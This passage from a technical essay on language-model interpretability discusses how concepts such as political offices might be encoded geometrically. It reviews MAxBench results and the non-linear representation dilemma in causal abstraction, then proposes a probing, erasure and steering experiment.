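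The result for the mixture is weak evidence about whether a category consists of several regions, because the method keeps only the region most closely associated with the concept. If birds and fish had separate regions, the method would discard at least one of them and lose diversity. A fairer test would sample from all the regions that contain animals.

For the broad categories, the researchers withheld an entire class, such as birds, in half of their data splits and individual members in the other half. This resembles the earlier test on new offices, but the scores average over both kinds of split. They also counted outputs that named members missing from the data. On Gemma 3 1B, the best affine methods produced 72 unseen animals, compared with 41 for the difference of averages. This count can't show that the shape contains those animals, because a model that has started to write about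 animals can name ones that the shape doesn't contain.

One control used unrelated nouns, such as "bird", "king" and "window", which should score poorly and need many dimensions. On Gemma 3 1B and Llama, they did. But on Gemma 3 27B, some real concepts scored lower than the unrelated nouns, and some methods gave the same result on Qwen. Either none of the tested shapes fits those concepts well or the methods failed to find the right one. A similar test on politicians would therefore need a random group of occupations for comparison.

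### A map that can fit anything

The shapes in MAxBench are all fairly simple. If none of them works, a researcher might let a neural network learn the shape instead, and accept the result if interventions succeed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that such success can be meaningless.

Their result concerns causal abstraction, which compares a network with a simpler algorithm for the same task. The algorithm has intermediate variables, such as "this person holds elected office". To test whether the network has such a variable, a researcher chooses an invertible map *φ* that turns an activation into new coordinates, and assigns some of those coordinates to the variable. The test then takes two inputs and proceeds as follows:

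1. Calculate *φ(h₁)* and *φ(h₂)* from the activations for the two inputs.
2. Replace the variable's coordinates in *φ(h₁)* with those from *φ(h₂)*.
3. Apply *φ⁻¹* to turn the result back into an activation, and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search uses a linear *φ* that can only rotate or reflect the activation space, so it can only find variables in flat subspaces. A non-linear *φ* can also find variables on curves or in scattered regions.

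Suppose a network correctly classifies biographies by whether the person holds elected office. A sensible algorithm identifies the office and then looks up whether it is elected. An absurd algorithm finds the right answer, reverses it if the person's name has an even number of letters, then checks the name again and reverses it back. If we replace only the result of the first name check with the result from another biography, the absurd algorithm's answer should flip whenever one name has an even number of letters and the other has an odd number. The theorem implies that some non-linear *φ* makes the network pass every such test for the absurd algorithm too.

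Sutter and colleagues make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that they could appear in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
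- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on real inputs producing only countably many activations in a space with uncountably many points. The map *φ* can therefore give each real activation a code in which each coordinate identifies the entire input. After a swap, the coordinates come from two different inputs. If no real input produces that combination, *φ⁻¹* can map it to an unused activation from which the network produces the answer the algorithm requires. In effect, the map identifies both inputs and computes the algorithm's answer, and the network only outputs it.

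The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. The researchers proved that randomly initialised transformers almost surely give different inputs different activations if computed with unlimited precision. The output layer can make some words impossible to predict, which would violate the third assumption, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice. However, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and training might never find it.

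### Aligning untrained networks

The theorem doesn't cover networks that fail at the task, so Sutter and colleagues tested some. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm's intermediate variable is the order in which the two names appear. With a non-linear *φ*, interchange accuracy reached 100% on Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear *φ*, interchange accuracy rose roughly as the model got better at the task, and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

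In another experiment, researchers trained small networks to use a particular algorithm, so they knew which one each network used. The task combined three comparisons with "and" and "or", and two algorithms solved it by different intermediate steps. In a network trained on one algorithm, linear maps at the second layer matched that algorithm almost perfectly but reached only about 75% for the other. In a network trained on the other algorithm, linear maps reached about 65% for the first. Non-linear maps scored close to 100% for both algorithms in both networks, so the researchers could not use those scores to tell which algorithm a network used.

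Training did not always find the map guaranteed by the theorem. In one algorithm for a task that compares pairs of vectors, the only intermediate variable was an exact copy of the first vector, and all the maps stayed near chance (50%). The non-linear map matched over 99% of its training examples when trained on 1,000, but at most 55% when trained on 1.28 million, so it probably lacked the capacity to encode them all.

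### Limits on the map

A simple response is to allow only linear maps, but that assumes the concept is encoded linearly, which is what the intervention is meant to test. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect a linear encoding. Otherwise, they see no principled way to trade accuracy against the map's complexity. The same problem arose with probes. Selectivity and description length helped to show when a probe was memorising, but they did not identify the right encoding.

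Even linear maps may need limits, because they can amplify a faint trace until it looks like a clear variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representation through linear maps that can't make any vector longer, which would rule out such amplification. But whether a map lengthens vectors depends on the units of the activation, so the limit means little unless the researcher also fixes the scale.

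Philosophers have long faced a similar problem. If any mapping between physical and computational states is acceptable, a rock or a wall might count as running almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss these triviality arguments and suggest that the question of which mappings to allow is best studied through generalisation and prediction. For example, a mapping built as a lookup table for known inputs should fail on new ones.

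Sutter and colleagues found some support for this. In their main experiment with names, the new test sentences reused names from training. When they used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the untrained network but still worked perfectly on the trained one, where the linear map also worked fairly well. Testing on new names therefore separated a network that could do the task from one that couldn't. It doesn't show that the trained network's encoding is non-linear, because the more powerful non-linear map may still do part of the computation.

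For political offices, the map should therefore work for people and offices that were not in its training data, and fail on an untrained copy of the model. It is safer still to fit the shape to activations before looking at the model's outputs, as most of the MAxBench methods do, because a curve fitted to average activations uses no information about which activations produce the desired answers.

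### Predictions for the four shapes

For each shape, the table gives the result we would expect if that shape fully described how the model encodes political offices. "Normal outputs" means answers like those the model gives for real text.

| Test | Single direction | Flat subspace | Curved manifold | Separate regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear against stronger probes | A linear probe detects politicians as well as any other | One linear probe per office is enough | Stronger probes gain on groups of offices, and on membership if non-members lie inside the bend | Stronger probes gain as they get wider, unless the regions share a component |
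| Offices left out of the fit | The same direction detects them | They lie close to the fitted subspace | They lie on the curve, at their place in the order | They lie outside the fitted regions |
| Dimensions needed | One | Several, but well below the number of offices | Several to contain the curve, but one number to fix a position on it | Up to one fewer than the number of offices for the centres, plus local directions that differ by region |
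| Erasure | Removing one direction leaves no probe able to detect politicians | Removing the differences between office averages leaves nothing to read | Same as for a flat subspace | Non-linear probes may still read the local differences |
| Space between offices | Texts spread along a line | Texts spread across the subspace | Texts fill the curve but not the inside of the bend | Few texts lie between the centres |
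| Steering | The output runs through the offices in a single order | Straight paths give normal outputs | Only paths along the curve give normal outputs | The answer is steady within a region and switches at its edge |

No single test separates all four shapes. The tests in the last two rows are the most useful for distinguishing flat, curved and clustered arrangements, although steering results depend on the layer, as they did for weekdays.

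Membership and value may also fit different columns, so an experiment needs to test them separately.

### A proposed experiment on political offices

The sample sizes and thresholds in this proposed design are suggestions. The design uses 60 occupations. Twenty are political offices, four from each of five families: national legislators, regional and local legislators, national executives, regional and local executives, and party or parliamentary leaders. Another 20 are close to politics, such as lobbyist, diplomat and civil servant, and the remaining 20 are far from it, such as dentist and violinist.

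**People and passages.** The dataset has 250 people per occupation and two short passages per person, for a total of 15,000 people and 30,000 passages. The passages describe what a person does without naming the occupation. One passage uses the person's real name and the other an invented name, which helps to separate the information in the passage from what the model learned about the person in training. The researcher balances gender, country, period and length across occupations as far as possible, labels each passage by the job it describes, and checks a random sample of 600 by hand.

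The researcher gives the models each passage twice, once with a prompt for the person's occupation and once with a question about whether the person is a politician. Since a model may arrange the same offices differently for different tasks, the researcher analyses the two sets of activations separately. The activations come from the last prompt position at three depths in three open models, and from untrained copies of those models.

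The data is split five times. Each split holds out one family of offices, four occupations close to politics, four occupations far from it, and 50 people from each remaining occupation. This leaves 200 people in each of 48 occupations for training, or 9,600 in total, which is too many for a linear probe in 4,096 dimensions to fit most random assignments of labels. All passages about a person stay on the same side of the split.

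**Probes and erasure.** The researcher trains a linear probe, a product of two linear scores, and MLPs of several widths, and measures their accuracy separately on new people and new occupations. Only a third of the occupations are political, so accuracy should be the average of the accuracy on politicians and the accuracy on everyone else, so that guessing scores 50%. The researcher also trains the same kinds of probes on 20 random groupings of 20 occupations each. After LEACE with yes-or-no labels, and again after LEACE with all 60 occupation labels, the researcher trains new probes to measure how much information they can still recover.

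Adding more people per office would do little to make the result for new offices more precise. If accuracy varies between offices with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average over 20 offices has a standard error of 15/√20, or about 3.4 points, regardless of how many people the dataset contains for each office. Comparing two probes on the same offices can be more precise, because an office that is hard for one probe is often hard for the other.

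The researcher first reduces the activations to the roughly 100 directions of greatest variation to limit noise, and checks that the probes lose little accuracy. The researcher then fits four candidate shapes: a line with an offset, affine subspaces of 2 to 16 dimensions, a curve, and mixtures with 5, 10 or 20 regions. Each shape is scored by the likelihood it assigns to activations for people not used in the fitting, so memorising the training data doesn't improve a more flexible shape's score.

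To test for a curve, the researcher would need to choose the order of the offices before looking at the activations, for example by asking a hundred people to rank them by seniority. The researcher would then fit the same kind of curve to 1,000 random orders. If the seniority curve doesn't predict activations for people left out of the fit better than at least 95% of the random-order curves, the result doesn't support ordering the offices by seniority. The researcher would also repeat the fit after removing the directions for age and period.

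The researcher looks for gaps by measuring the density of activations between the two centres in each of the 190 pairs of offices. Applying the same method to artificial data from a single Gaussian cloud with the same overall spread shows how many dips in density it finds by chance. Activations from passages about people who hold two offices at once, or who are moving from one to another, could plausibly fill the gaps.

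**Steering.** For 40 pairs of offices and 25 passages per pair, the researcher moves the activation from one office's centre to the other's in 11 positions, along three paths:

- a straight line between the two centres
- the fitted curve
- a chain of straight segments through the centres of the offices that lie between them on the curve

This takes 33,000 runs for each model, layer and prompt. The chain is a control. If it works as well as the curve, there is no evidence that the bend between offices matters. Moves of the same length in random directions and towards the dentists' centre show how easily any large change disrupts the answer.

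At every position, the researcher records the probabilities of all 60 occupations and of the answer that the person is a politician, then compares them with the outputs for real passages to see where the recorded probabilities become abnormal.

The researcher should set the rules for the verdict before the analysis. For example, membership might count as linear if the linear probe reaches 80% on new offices and comes within five points of the best stronger probe. Offices might count as separate regions only if there are more dips than in the artificial data, the mixture predicts new people best, and steering produces steady answers with abrupt switches at more than one layer. If no simple shape passes, a learned non-linear map is a reasonable next step, but it should be required to work on the family of offices left out of its training and to fail on the untrained copy.
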